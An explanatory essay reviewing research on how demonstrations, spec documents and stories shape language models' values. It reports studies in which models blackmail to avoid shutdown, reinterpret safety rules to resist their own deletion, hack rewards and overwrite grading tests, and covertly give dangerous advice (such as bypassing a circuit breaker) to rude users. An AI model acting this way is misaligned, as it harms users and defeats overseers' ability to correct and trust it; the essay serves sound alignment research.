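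| Declined temptations with ethical reasoning, about 30M tokens | about 3% |
| Declined temptations with ethical reasoning, 85M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

The advice model also scored best overall on misaligned behaviour in a separate automated audit, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger temptation sets. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on temptation scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on temptation scenarios.

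The last row of the table complicates the claim that reasons are what matters. Claude first wrote each answer with a relevant part of its constitution in its instructions. A fresh instance of Claude then read the whole conversation and the same part of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without the rewrite, the data barely helped. Yet the original answers were also advice from a generally well-behaved model that had been given part of the constitution, and they presumably gave reasons too. It seems that the reasons have to be good ones, although Kutasov and colleagues did not establish which changes made the difference.

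The temptation data reached 3% without such a rewrite. Perhaps it resembled the test closely enough to make up for weaker responses. If so, the quality of the reasoning matters most when a model has to apply a lesson to a different kind of situation.

After training on the advice data, a model facing the blackmail scenario listed five options, starting with blackmail. It rejected blackmail because that would violate the man's privacy for the model's own benefit, and added that an AI willing to blackmail its operators is the kind people should shut down. The model had learned to reason this way from conversations about other people's dilemmas, and it did the same with its own.

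### Demonstrations against documents in Gemini

In June 2026, Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reported a comparison on Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a short document listing the traits they wanted and used a larger Gemini model to turn it into two kinds of training data. The first was Reddit threads, emails, research papers and other texts about a Gemini that has these traits, for use in midtraining. The second was single exchanges in which Gemini answers a difficult request for advice in a way that shows a trait. As at Anthropic, the model drafted each answer with the trait in its instructions, revised it in a separate conversation, and was then trained on the revised answer without the instructions.

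The team chose four tests that differed from these short exchanges. In one, Gemini plays a therapist whose client has increasingly severe delusions, to see whether it endorses them. Another gives Gemini a performance target that it can reach only by breaking a constraint. The third is the agentic misalignment evaluation. In the fourth, an auditor model spends five turns trying to make Gemini violate a particular trait, changing tactics as it goes.

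Demonstrations improved the results on all four tests, by amounts the team called mild to significant. Midtraining improved the results on most of them and often added to the benefit of demonstrations. This is good evidence that chat data can teach values that carry over to other settings, especially because the training conversations had one turn and no tools, while the tests involved long arguments and office email.

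When asked open questions such as "What are three important values?", midtrained models named the intended traits far more often than models trained on demonstrations alone. But early midtrained models could recall the traits without reliably acting on them in conversation. The researchers also spent many weeks getting no benefit from midtraining, which often damaged the model's general abilities. Developers with only a few weeks might reasonably start with demonstrations.

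Demonstrations also caused problems. To teach Gemini when to act independently, the team wrote examples in which the model asks users to clarify vague requests. Each example was sensible, but there were so many that the model started asking users to clarify "What is 1+1?" Explaining the reasoning in each response might not prevent this, because the mistake was in the dataset's overall pattern. Mixing in ordinary chat data helped with such problems.

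Google DeepMind also tried training on preference pairs, pairing each good response with one written without the trait. Ordinary DPO mostly made the worse responses extremely unlikely instead of making the better ones more likely, which its loss allows. A modified version avoided this and sometimes did slightly better than demonstrations, but it was harder to tune, and the team decided it was not worth the trouble.

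Commonly used preference pairs may do even less. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on 550 contested questions during training. Finetuning on demonstrations changed these positions quickly. For one small Llama model, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with most of the rise in the first tenth of training. Preference training on a widely used dataset usually changed positions much less, because the better and worse responses expressed nearly the same values. Preference training could also change the model's positions when the researchers made pairs that differed clearly in values.

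### Rewarding good judgement

OpenAI has tested whether chat training can produce broad values without anyone writing exemplary responses. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated realistic conversations from fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one, an engineer has 50 minutes to make the lights on a fleet of warehouse robots look brighter for an important visitor, which would require new firmware. The criteria favor the least risky plan and require the response to include conditions for stopping and state the remaining risk plainly.

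These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run. The resulting model did better than one trained with the same amount of computing on standard data alone on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its scores across all 53 were an average of 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and it did significantly worse on three tests.

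A narrower experiment used only health conversations for the 5%. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests, including some far from medicine. On programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The model generalized impressively from isolated exchanges, even though nothing in the training resembled a story about an AI.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also kept all the conversations but replaced the criteria with a general reward for being helpful and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the original criteria led to significant improvement on seven. The improvement evidently depends on how responses are judged, not just on including difficult situations in training. The trained model refused more requests, 2.7% instead of 1.5% in everyday chats, but it still scored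 higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

The study shows that chat training can spread good behaviour widely, but it counts slightly against the idea that a model must be given good reasons for this to happen. The criteria mostly describe what a response should do, although some reward a model for stating its uncertainty. The model may still have worked out reasons while practising, or drawn on reasons learned in pretraining. The study compared this training with standard reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether documents or stories would have worked better.

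Training with a bad reward can also weaken the effect of good examples. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers trained some models on demonstrations from 200 cases, keeping only those free of misaligned strategies. They then rewarded these models, and others that had not been trained on the demonstrations, only for succeeding at persuasion. Some of the models trained on demonstrations behaved better than the others at the same point in the reward training, but the demonstrations did not durably prevent misaligned strategies. The researchers selected the demonstrations for their conduct, so the experiment leaves open whether demonstrations that also explained that conduct would have had a longer-lasting effect.

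### What else a single value teaches

Teaching a model one value through demonstrations may accidentally change its other values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured this for 66 values from Claude's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and preferring reversible actions. They generated 5,000 demonstrations for each value and trained four base models on one value at a time. For 49 of the values, they also found 4,000 preference pairs per value in existing datasets and trained separate models on those.

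They tested every model on about 11,000 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If $a$ is how well the original model follows a value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a'$ is the figure after training, then the effect of an improvement is

$$G = \frac{a' - a}{1 - a}$$

This is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. For example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 gives 0.25. For declines, the denominator is $a$ instead. On the value it was meant to teach, training achieved 26% to 42% of the possible improvement on average, depending on the model and method. Effects on other values were smaller.

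The pattern of these side effects was similar across the eight combinations of model and method, with an average correlation of 0.76. The correlations were 0.87 to 0.94 between different models trained with the same method, but only 0.58 to 0.69 between demonstrations and preference pairs, even for the same model. The training method therefore affected what else a model learned more than the choice of model did. However, the pairs came from existing datasets and the demonstrations were new, so the difference might be due to their content.

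The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how much training on one affected the other, with a correlation of just 0.05. The similarity between the model's internal activity when applying the two values was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. Two values with similar descriptions may therefore have little to do with each other in the model.

These demonstrations came from instructions that declared one value the highest priority without explaining why it mattered. They show that fairly plain examples can shift a model's values considerably. But Liu and colleagues did not vary the reasons, so nobody knows whether a good explanation would limit the side effects.

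### How much of a story a demonstration can hold

The best demonstrations already contain much of what advocates of stories want. They show which options the Assistant considered and why it rejected some of them.

Some reasons are hard to state in a chat, though. If Tern told Marek that it knew about the affair and had decided not to use it, Marek would read that as a threat. Tern would have to explain its reason in a chain of thought or a message to somebody else, whereas a narrator could state it directly.

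The advice data avoids the problem by having a user ask for the reasons. It also contains a good deal of narrative. The man from the power grid has a motive, a history, a tempting shortcut and something to lose, and Claude comments on his choice much as a narrator might. Because the conversations share several elements with stories, their success is weaker evidence against stories than it first appears. The main thing they lack is an ending. The model reads what might happen if the man raises the limit, but the conversation stops before he decides anything.

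## The case for explaining principles first and demonstrating them afterwards

Stories and well-argued demonstrations both explain why a character acted as it did. Some researchers think that this explanation produces most of the training's effect, and that developers should therefore state it plainly. On this third view, a developer first trains the model on documents explaining its principles and the reasons for them, then on demonstrations of those principles in use. In Tern's case, the model would start with many articles explaining why an assistant must not use private mail against people. After that, the short note about handover and open shipments might be enough of a demonstration, even without a plot, because the model would already have an explanation for it.

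Kutasov and colleagues also found that teaching principles and demonstrating them worked best together, but their documents included stories. The same week, Anthropic published a study of model specs that provides the clearest evidence for doing without stories.

### Why correct behaviour doesn't reveal its motive

The underlying argument is that good behaviour in training usually fits more than one motive. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how a learning system can learn to pursue the wrong goal even when all its feedback is correct. Two versions of a model may both do well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which version training produces depends on the system's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random numbers it starts from.

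In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent plays a game in which it earns points for apples while monsters chase it. Shields protect the agent but earn nothing. The agent was trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and then played for 200 steps. Once it had destroyed the monsters, it still chose shields over apples. In a short game, an agent that always prefers shields plays nearly the same way as one that prefers them only when monsters are near.

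A language model made a similar mistake. Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's Gopher ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. When they asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?"

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general point as a lemma. If the same actions are best for both the intended goal and an unintended one in every training situation, training can produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in new situations. The lemma doesn't establish how often this happens.

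*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models attribute a user's choices to a value or to a superficial feature when both explain the choices equally well. The researchers showed each model up to 40 choices by an imaginary user who always picked options with the same value and the same feature. For example, the user might choose a harmless assistant with formal language over a just assistant with informal language. The researchers then swapped the features, so that the harmless assistant was informal and the just one formal, and asked which the user would choose. Across nine models, the prediction followed the value 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling the models to look for the deeper value helped somewhat but left them below 50%. The models saw these choices in a prompt and did not train on them, so finetuning might work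 differently.

Shah and colleagues' game suggests another remedy. An agent trained on games of 100 steps encountered stretches without monsters and learned to go for the apples. Developers could likewise keep adding varied demonstrations until only the intended motive fits them all. But they would have to think of the situations in which different motives lead to different behavior, and a general-purpose assistant will encounter many that nobody thought of.

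### Two reasons for preferring cream cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried to supply the motive directly. Before finetuning the model on demonstrations, they added a midtraining stage in which it learned from synthetic documents about its model spec, a statement similar to Claude's constitution. These documents include memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*.

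In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, the demonstrations are chats in which the Assistant expresses tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these tastes because they value affordability, because they value American things, or just because they like those cheeses. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the tastes by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same cheese chats.

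The two models learned different values. The first preferred more affordable items even in areas the chats never mentioned, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Because the finetuning was identical, the difference must come from the documents.

Li and colleagues also trained models on the documents and some general chat data, without the cheese chats. These models showed the intended values less strongly, so the demonstrations contributed too. The Decoder reports that the documents had to explain the tastes as a result of the value, and that mentioning both was not enough.

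### A calculation with three possible characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a way to think about this result. It treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character, since some characters would be more likely than others to give that response. Statements about the Assistant are also evidence. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of a sentence saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this.

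Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why documents could matter so much when demonstrations are ambiguous. Let $v_1$ be the hypothesis that the Assistant values affordability and $v_2$ that it values American things. If $M$ stands for the documents and $D$ for the demonstrations, then

$$\frac{p(v_1 \mid M, D)}{p(v_2 \mid M, D)} = \frac{p(v_1 \mid M)}{p(v_2 \mid M)} \times \frac{p(D \mid v_1)}{p(D \mid v_2)}$$

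provided that the demonstrations depend only on the Assistant's values. If both values predict the cheese preferences equally well, the last fraction is 1. Odds of 10 to 1 after the documents will still be 10 to 1 after ten demonstrations, or ten thousand.

Demonstrations can still make both values more likely than the possibility that the Assistant has no consistent preferences. Suppose the documents leave a 30% probability that the Assistant values affordability, 3% that it values American things, and 67% that it has no consistent preferences. Each cheese choice has probability 0.9 under either value and 0.5 under no consistent preferences. Ten demonstrations then favour each value over no consistent preferences by a factor of $(0.9/0.5)^{10}$, or about 357. The probabilities become roughly 90%, 9% and less than 1%. The demonstrations make it nearly certain that the Assistant has one of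 the two values, but affordability remains ten times as likely as valuing American things because of the documents.

This calculation is an illustration, not Li and colleagues' own model. It also leaves out the possibility that the Assistant cares only about cheese. That possibility would fit the chats as well as either value does, so the documents would also have to make it unlikely.

### The cheese experiment in six models

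Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models, as closely as the published materials allowed. They wanted to know whether documents change what a model learns from demonstrations, or whether each simply has its own effect. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows a value, with plus and minus signs for the presence or absence of documents and cheese chats, their measure is

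$$T(+M,+D) - T(-M,+D) - T(+M,-D) + T(-M,-D)$$

A positive result means that the documents and chats together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Of twelve results (two values in each of six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could have been zero. The largest was about 0.20, for affordability in Mistral's Nemo model, which showed no clear effect for American values. Llama showed a clear effect for American values but not for affordability. In three models, the documents about American values produced more pro-American answers without the cheese chats than with them.

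Baines and colleagues conclude that the combined effect is small and inconsistent, while the documents often shift values by themselves. With one training run per condition, some of the inconsistency may be chance. Their measure also gives lower scores to documents that work very well alone, because the demonstrations then have little left to add. In the calculation above, if each value had a 3% probability without documents, the measure is about 0.15 for affordability. If the documents had instead raised affordability to 80% and kept the odds between the values at 10 to 1, it would be about −0.34. The replication therefore weakens the claim that documents mainly affect how a model interprets later demonstrations, but it doesn't refute the broader idea that documents teach values.

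### From cheese to blackmail

For a more serious test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting goals. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model that knows little about its situation should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about ceasing to exist.

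The demonstrations were single exchanges that followed the spec, with or without a chain of thought. The version with a chain of thought uses the finetuning stage from deliberative alignment. The researchers then ran the agentic misalignment evaluation.

Baines and colleagues later tested the released models again. The table gives the average misalignment rates from both studies.

| Additional training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, retested |
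|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with written reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Adding documents has a very large and reproducible benefit for Qwen2.5 but a much weaker one for Qwen3. Demonstrations had already removed most of Qwen3's misbehaviour, and in the retest the documents lowered the rate only from 14% to 11%.

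Training on documents and then on demonstrations without written reasoning also did better, on both models, than training only on demonstrations with reasoning. Some developers would value that even if the improvement were modest, because they want to read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, and training directly on the chain of thought could make it less revealing.

The models' reasoning changed as well. According to The Decoder, models trained without the documents often justified harm by citing urgency or their own survival, or by playing down the consequences. Models trained with the documents accepted their impermanence and recognized their bias towards self-preservation. These are themes of the spec, which suggests that its arguments influenced the models' reasoning. The office emails were unlike the training conversations, but the spec still matched the test closely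 because it addressed the motive that the emails are designed to provoke. Documents explaining a more distant principle, such as honesty about one's mistakes, might have reduced blackmail much less.

The order of training is another complication. A reader of the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining* argued that a model should learn its spec before it has any concept of itself, because otherwise it might treat the documents as instructions for a part its developers want it to play. Li's team agreed that the order matters, and the cheese experiment had used base models. For the agentic tests, however, they gave the documents to models already trained as assistants, to see whether the method would help models in actual use. The agentic tests produced the most striking results, so those results come from a different order than the one the team normally recommends.

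### How many demonstrations the documents replace

Li and colleagues also kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Adding the documents reduced misalignment at every number of demonstrations tested. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to do as well as it did without them. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did.

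These figures don't account for the documents themselves, and each comes from a single training run. Needing fewer demonstrations helps most when a developer can't easily produce good ones, and less when the developer can generate another 50,000 by machine.

The advantage of explaining principles first can disappear with enough demonstrations. Qwen3 trained only on demonstrations with written reasoning eventually caught up with the version first trained on documents, and both came close to zero misalignment, though a harder test might still show a difference. This makes sense if the documents mainly supply a missing motive. Written reasoning includes the motive, so many demonstrations with it could teach the same thing. More bare demonstrations would not help in the same way if they were all also consistent with the wrong motive.

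A few contrary demonstrations can sharply increase misalignment. Baines and colleagues trained their own versions of the models and replaced some of the good responses with ones that violated the spec. In Qwen2.5 trained with the documents, replacing 2% of the responses raised misalignment from 6% to 31%, and replacing 20% raised it to 67%, its rate before any of this training. The documents still helped when 2% were replaced, since misalignment reached 65% without them. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the responses were replaced.

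Li and colleagues had found a gentler rise in their version of this test. But their curve for Qwen2.5 started at about 50% misalignment with no bad responses, although they reported 5% elsewhere for the same training.

Bayes's rule helps show why so few examples might matter. If a contrary response is nine times as probable under a rival value, two such responses turn odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the intended value into about 8 to 1 against it. Baines and colleagues found the effects of training on documents similarly fragile in a simulated ship-dispatching task. The Decoder notes that Li and colleagues did not test their method against reinforcement learning, which can put much more pressure on a model than finetuning does.

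### Rules with reasons and rules with more rules

Developers disagree about how much of a spec should be rules and how much explanation. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, while Claude's constitution tries to cultivate judgement. Li and colleagues used their method to compare the two approaches. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and a third divided each rule into many narrower subrules. The second and third specs were the same length, and they used the same amount of training data for all three.

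Explanations and subrules both reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. A longer, more detailed spec therefore helps even when it gives no reasons, and comparing explained rules only with bare ones would have exaggerated the value of explanation.

Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In The Decoder's example, a model argues that its own deletion would be the kind of irreversible action its rules are meant to prevent. Qwen2.5 engaged in policy misuse in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

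A plausible explanation is that reasons limit how a model can interpret a rule. A model could read "avoid irreversible actions" as a rule against deleting an AI, but that reading is much harder to defend if the spec says the rule exists so that people can correct an AI's mistakes. The evidence for this is mostly from Qwen2.5, since Qwen3 seldom misused its rules in the first place.

Reasons also seem to work better when they are specific. The Decoder reports that concrete guidance did better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human. Google DeepMind came to a similar view while training Gemini. It based its early documents on a short list of traits, which were forced into situations where they didn't belong. The best version explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them, though the team did not test this change separately.

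Even a carefully written principle may not have the effect its wording suggests. Liu and colleagues took up Li and colleagues' call for experiments on specs. They predicted the side effects of training much better by comparing sample responses that followed or violated each value than by comparing the values' descriptions. They did not train on documents, which might produce different results. But their finding suggests that a spec's writers should show how a principle applies in particular cases, which stories do well.

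### Whether a story could do the explaining

Li and colleagues did not test whether a story would have the same effect as an explanation. Their documents already included case studies, which resemble short narratives. A story can state that an action follows from a value, as when Tern closes the receipt because Marek had not shared his mail for use in blackmail. The finding that documents must explicitly connect behaviour to values therefore rules out only stories that leave the connection implicit.

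Google DeepMind's method leaves even more room for narrative. Before writing each document, the team decided how it would convey the reason for Gemini's action. Somebody might quote Gemini's explanation, an observer might infer the reason, or the consequences might make it clear. But in many early documents, a character criticized Gemini for an action and then realized that Gemini had been right, which the team thought sent the model a muddled signal.

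The cheese experiment would be a good way to compare the two formats. One set of documents could explain why affordability matters, and another of equal length could tell stories about an AI that chooses cheaper things for the same reasons. A third set could keep the plots but remove the reasons. After training a model on each set and then on the same cheese chats, researchers could test which models preferred affordable art and transport. If the explanations and the full stories worked equally well and the stories without reasons did not, the reasons would be responsible for the effect. If the full stories worked better than the explanations, narrative would be adding something that this third view does not account for.

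## Do models take on the traits of characters in stories?

The case for stories depends on out-of-context reasoning, which demonstrations don't require. A model trained on the story about Tern could become very good at writing about discreet email assistants and still use private emails as leverage when it manages a real inbox.

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers in a single step who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model has to work out the year without writing it down. For Tern's story to affect a model's behavior, the model would similarly have to treat a real inbox as the kind of situation the story was about, and the Assistant as the kind of character who acts like Tern.

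### Acting on a description

In an early experiment, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German, and Aardvark, which replies to the name of a country with its calling code. The researchers then gave the model a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether it did that chatbot's task.

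After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 did the right task in at most 6% of cases, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. When they used varied paraphrases instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. The improvement is a good argument for the variety in later sets of synthetic documents.

Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but acting on them was harder. Google DeepMind later found the same gap between recalling and acting in early midtrained versions of Gemini. Combining two documents was harder still. The best model scored 9% when the prompt mentioned only the company behind a chatbot and a separate document linked the company to the chatbot.

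A further difficulty is that a model may not recognize that a description applies to it. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with an amnesiac Brad Pitt, who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine but won't look for it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. In the chatbot experiments, the prompt specified which chatbot the model should be, but a story about Tern doesn't specify that a chat model should be Tern.

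Even a weak effect can matter if later training amplifies it. In another test, the researchers rewarded a small Llama model for writing positive film reviews and gave it a reward about ten times larger for writing in German. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. Models that had been trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon answered in German 88% of the time. Models trained the same way but without those descriptions never learned to answer in German.

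All these descriptions stated the relevant fact outright. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact that no single document contains. They trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements, each giving the distance or direction between "City 50337" and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning. Other models learned from individual coin flips whether a coin was biased.

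GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt instead of training on them. This suggests that the model worked out the city during training, rather than recalling distances and solving the puzzle when asked. But the ability was unreliable. The model failed entirely to learn some mathematical functions, and GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 on every task the researchers gave to both.

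### Documents about cheating

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which examines conduct rather than languages and cities. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents, each describing a fictional world. Claude often hacks its rewards in the first world, while in the second it never does and aims to fulfil what users want. The documents discuss reward hacking without giving examples of it.

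The researchers trained several base models on each set and gave them tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone, where a model could cheat by exaggerating the phone's features. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking was 4.7% before this training. It rose to 9.1% after the documents about a cheating Claude and fell to 3.5% after those about an honest one. In a separate Haiku model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. The two sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so exposure to the topic alone doesn't explain why the rates moved in opposite directions.

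The pattern had exceptions. One medium-sized model didn't cheat more after reading about a cheating Claude, and the smallest didn't cheat less after reading about an honest one. The documents about an honest Claude also had a side effect. In the largest model, the share of responses with written reasoning about how to maximize reward rose from 0.5% to 2.2%. Some of those documents had argued that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward, and the model apparently picked up the interest in reward along with the advice. (The documents about a cheating Claude raised the figure to 7.3%.)

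The effects also appeared in other tasks. After light training in answer formatting, a Haiku model trained on documents about a cheating Claude was more likely to tailor political answers to the user's views. It also tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without the documents. More realistic assistant training removed nearly all of the increase in deception and test tampering, but some smaller differences in reward hacking and flattery remained.

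These results show that text about an AI's conduct can change a model's conduct in either direction. However, Hu and colleagues used two sets of documents, of 92 million and 150 million tokens, and every document was about Claude or its training. A model that behaves the way these documents describe Claude is still close to Pangolin answering in German. A story about someone else is a harder test of whether models take on a character's traits.

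### Helpers who turn on rude people

*Story Imprinting* (2026), which the research group Truthful AI published in September, takes this to an extreme by training chat models on stories that contain no AI. The characters are people who ask for or give help. Each story is roughly 500 to 1,000 words long and has hardly any plot.

The researchers had a language model write a dialogue, then had a model add narration around it. In most experiments, they turned the result into a training example in which a user asks for a story and the Assistant replies with it. The request never mentions the trait under study. After training, they held ordinary conversations with the Assistant to see whether it had picked up the trait.

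In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, of which none, 100 or 2,000 involved sabotage. In the sabotage stories, a knowledgeable character gives good advice until the other person insults them, then stays friendly but slips in harmful advice. In the other stories, everyone is polite and the advice stays good. Another model then played the user in conversations on topics such as insulin doses, mortgages and software faults, and was rude in half of them. In one case, the Assistant gave careful advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but after an insult it recommended bypassing the breaker.

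After training that included 100 sabotage stories, under 2% of the total, the Assistant gave harmful advice to rude users in 16% of conversations and never to polite ones. The rate for rude users was 0.3% without any training and 0.9% after only benign stories. Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, gave harmful advice to rude users in 5% of conversations after only benign stories, 18.6% after 100 sabotage stories and 59.9% after 2,000.

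Some of these cases may be less sinister than they look, since an Assistant that drops its safety warning after an insult might be trying to placate a user who seems to have rejected the advice. To check this, the researchers wrote fixed conversations in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one, the user mentions a past allergic reaction to naproxen, later calls the Assistant's writing dull and robotic, and then asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen, which is related to naproxen.

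In the fixed conversations, the GPT-4.1 model trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never recommended the dangerous option, while the one trained on 2,000 did so in 8% to 64% of cases, depending on the scenario. The evidence that GPT-4.1 learned covert retaliation is strong for 2,000 stories and much weaker for 100. Even with 100, the sabotage stories must have caused most of the harmful advice in the freer conversations, since benign stories had almost no effect there. But the Assistant might have learned to give in to abuse rather than to punish it. Kimi-K2.6 recommended dangerous options in 3% to 22% of cases in the fixed conversations after training on 100 stories.

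### A dislike of spreadsheets that nobody mentions

The sabotage appears in what the characters say, so a model could learn it from the dialogue alone. Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* put the trait only in the narration. This experiment is the most informative for the debate about stories, because the character does the same good work throughout and only the narrator's description of it changes.

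A language model first wrote dialogues in which one character helps another, either with a spreadsheet or through a hard time such as a bereavement. The help is always competent, and neither character says how they feel about the task. A second model then added narration around the dialogues without changing them. In one version, body language and metaphor suggest that the helper enjoys spreadsheets and dislikes giving emotional support. Another version suggests the reverse, and a third describes the scene neutrally.

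In a story of the first kind, Mai opens the spreadsheet program before Marco finishes asking and rests her fingers on the keys, ready to type. In a story of the second kind, Reese stops in the middle of a keystroke. Both characters then give correct instructions.

To keep the attitude implicit, the researchers used two language models to check the narration of every story and discarded any story in which either model found an explicit preference. For example, a story was acceptable if a character's grip tightened on a pen, but not if a character had the posture of "someone leaning into unwanted labor."

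They trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of each version, four times per version. Then they asked it which of two tasks it would prefer, pairing each of 20 spreadsheet tasks with each of 20 emotional support tasks, in both orders. They also asked about tasks that weren't in the stories, such as solving a hard Sudoku or choosing a romance novel to suit someone's mood.

| Training | Chooses spreadsheets over emotional support | Chooses logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
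|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

Training on any stories can change a model's choices, so the neutral version serves as the baseline. Compared with that baseline, the implied attitudes raised the rate at which the model chose spreadsheets by 23 percentage points or lowered it by 27. Each story set implied liking one task and disliking the other, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two attitudes.

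The same method worked for Latin and botany. Kimi-K2.6 chose Latin 81% of the time after stories about helpers who seemed to like it, and 22% after stories about helpers who seemed not to. It also chose Ancient Greek over zoology more often after the first set of stories than after the second (84% against 28%), with a smaller difference for cryptography over the study of fungi (70% against 50%). GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern for both pairs of tasks, although even neutral stories made it choose spreadsheets less often.

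Without the narration, the dialogues used as demonstrations would not distinguish a willing helper from a reluctant one. The actions were equally good in every version, yet the model learned a different attitude from each. This directly supports the claim that a model can learn something from narration that correct behaviour leaves out. It also means that a model can learn an unwelcome attitude from a story about good conduct. If values work the same way, a model trained on a story in which Tern closes the hotel receipt with visible regret might learn to behave well but wish it could do otherwise.

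A preference for spreadsheets is much less than a value, though, and the model only had to choose a letter to show it. The experiment didn't test whether the Assistant's help with spreadsheets got worse.

### Which characters the Assistant resembles

A large collection of stories contains characters with conflicting traits, so the researchers also tested which ones a model picks up. They gave two kinds of character different odd habits. When someone tells a helpful character not to do something, that character starts bringing up facts about bees. A dismissive character in the same position brings up crows. In one story, a clerk at a clothing repair counter keeps trying to send a customer elsewhere. After she rules out machine stitching on her jacket, he tells her how fast a bee beats its wings. (The researchers trained a second set of models with the animals swapped, in case one was easier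 to learn.)

Kimi-K2.6 was trained on 4,000 stories about helpful characters and 4,000 about dismissive ones. When a user later told the Assistant not to do something, it showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The gap was smaller when both kinds of character were polite but had different roles. The Assistant then showed the habit of characters who give help about 30% of the time and the habit of those who ask for it about 20% of the time.

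The model had learned both habits. When a system message told it to be dismissive, the dismissive character's habit became the more common one. The researchers also tested a character who is sarcastic, answers in lists and ends every reply in French. As they gradually added these features to the Assistant's instructions, the sarcastic character's habit generally became more frequent and the ordinary helper's less frequent.

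Most of this training used the chat format, but the researchers also trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, directly on the text of the stories. They then gave it sample dialogues featuring either a courteous AI assistant or Fred, a man who would rather watch television than answer questions. The courteous assistant picked up the habits of helpful characters, while Fred picked up the habits of dismissive and sarcastic ones. So the effect doesn't require the chat format or a model already trained as an assistant.

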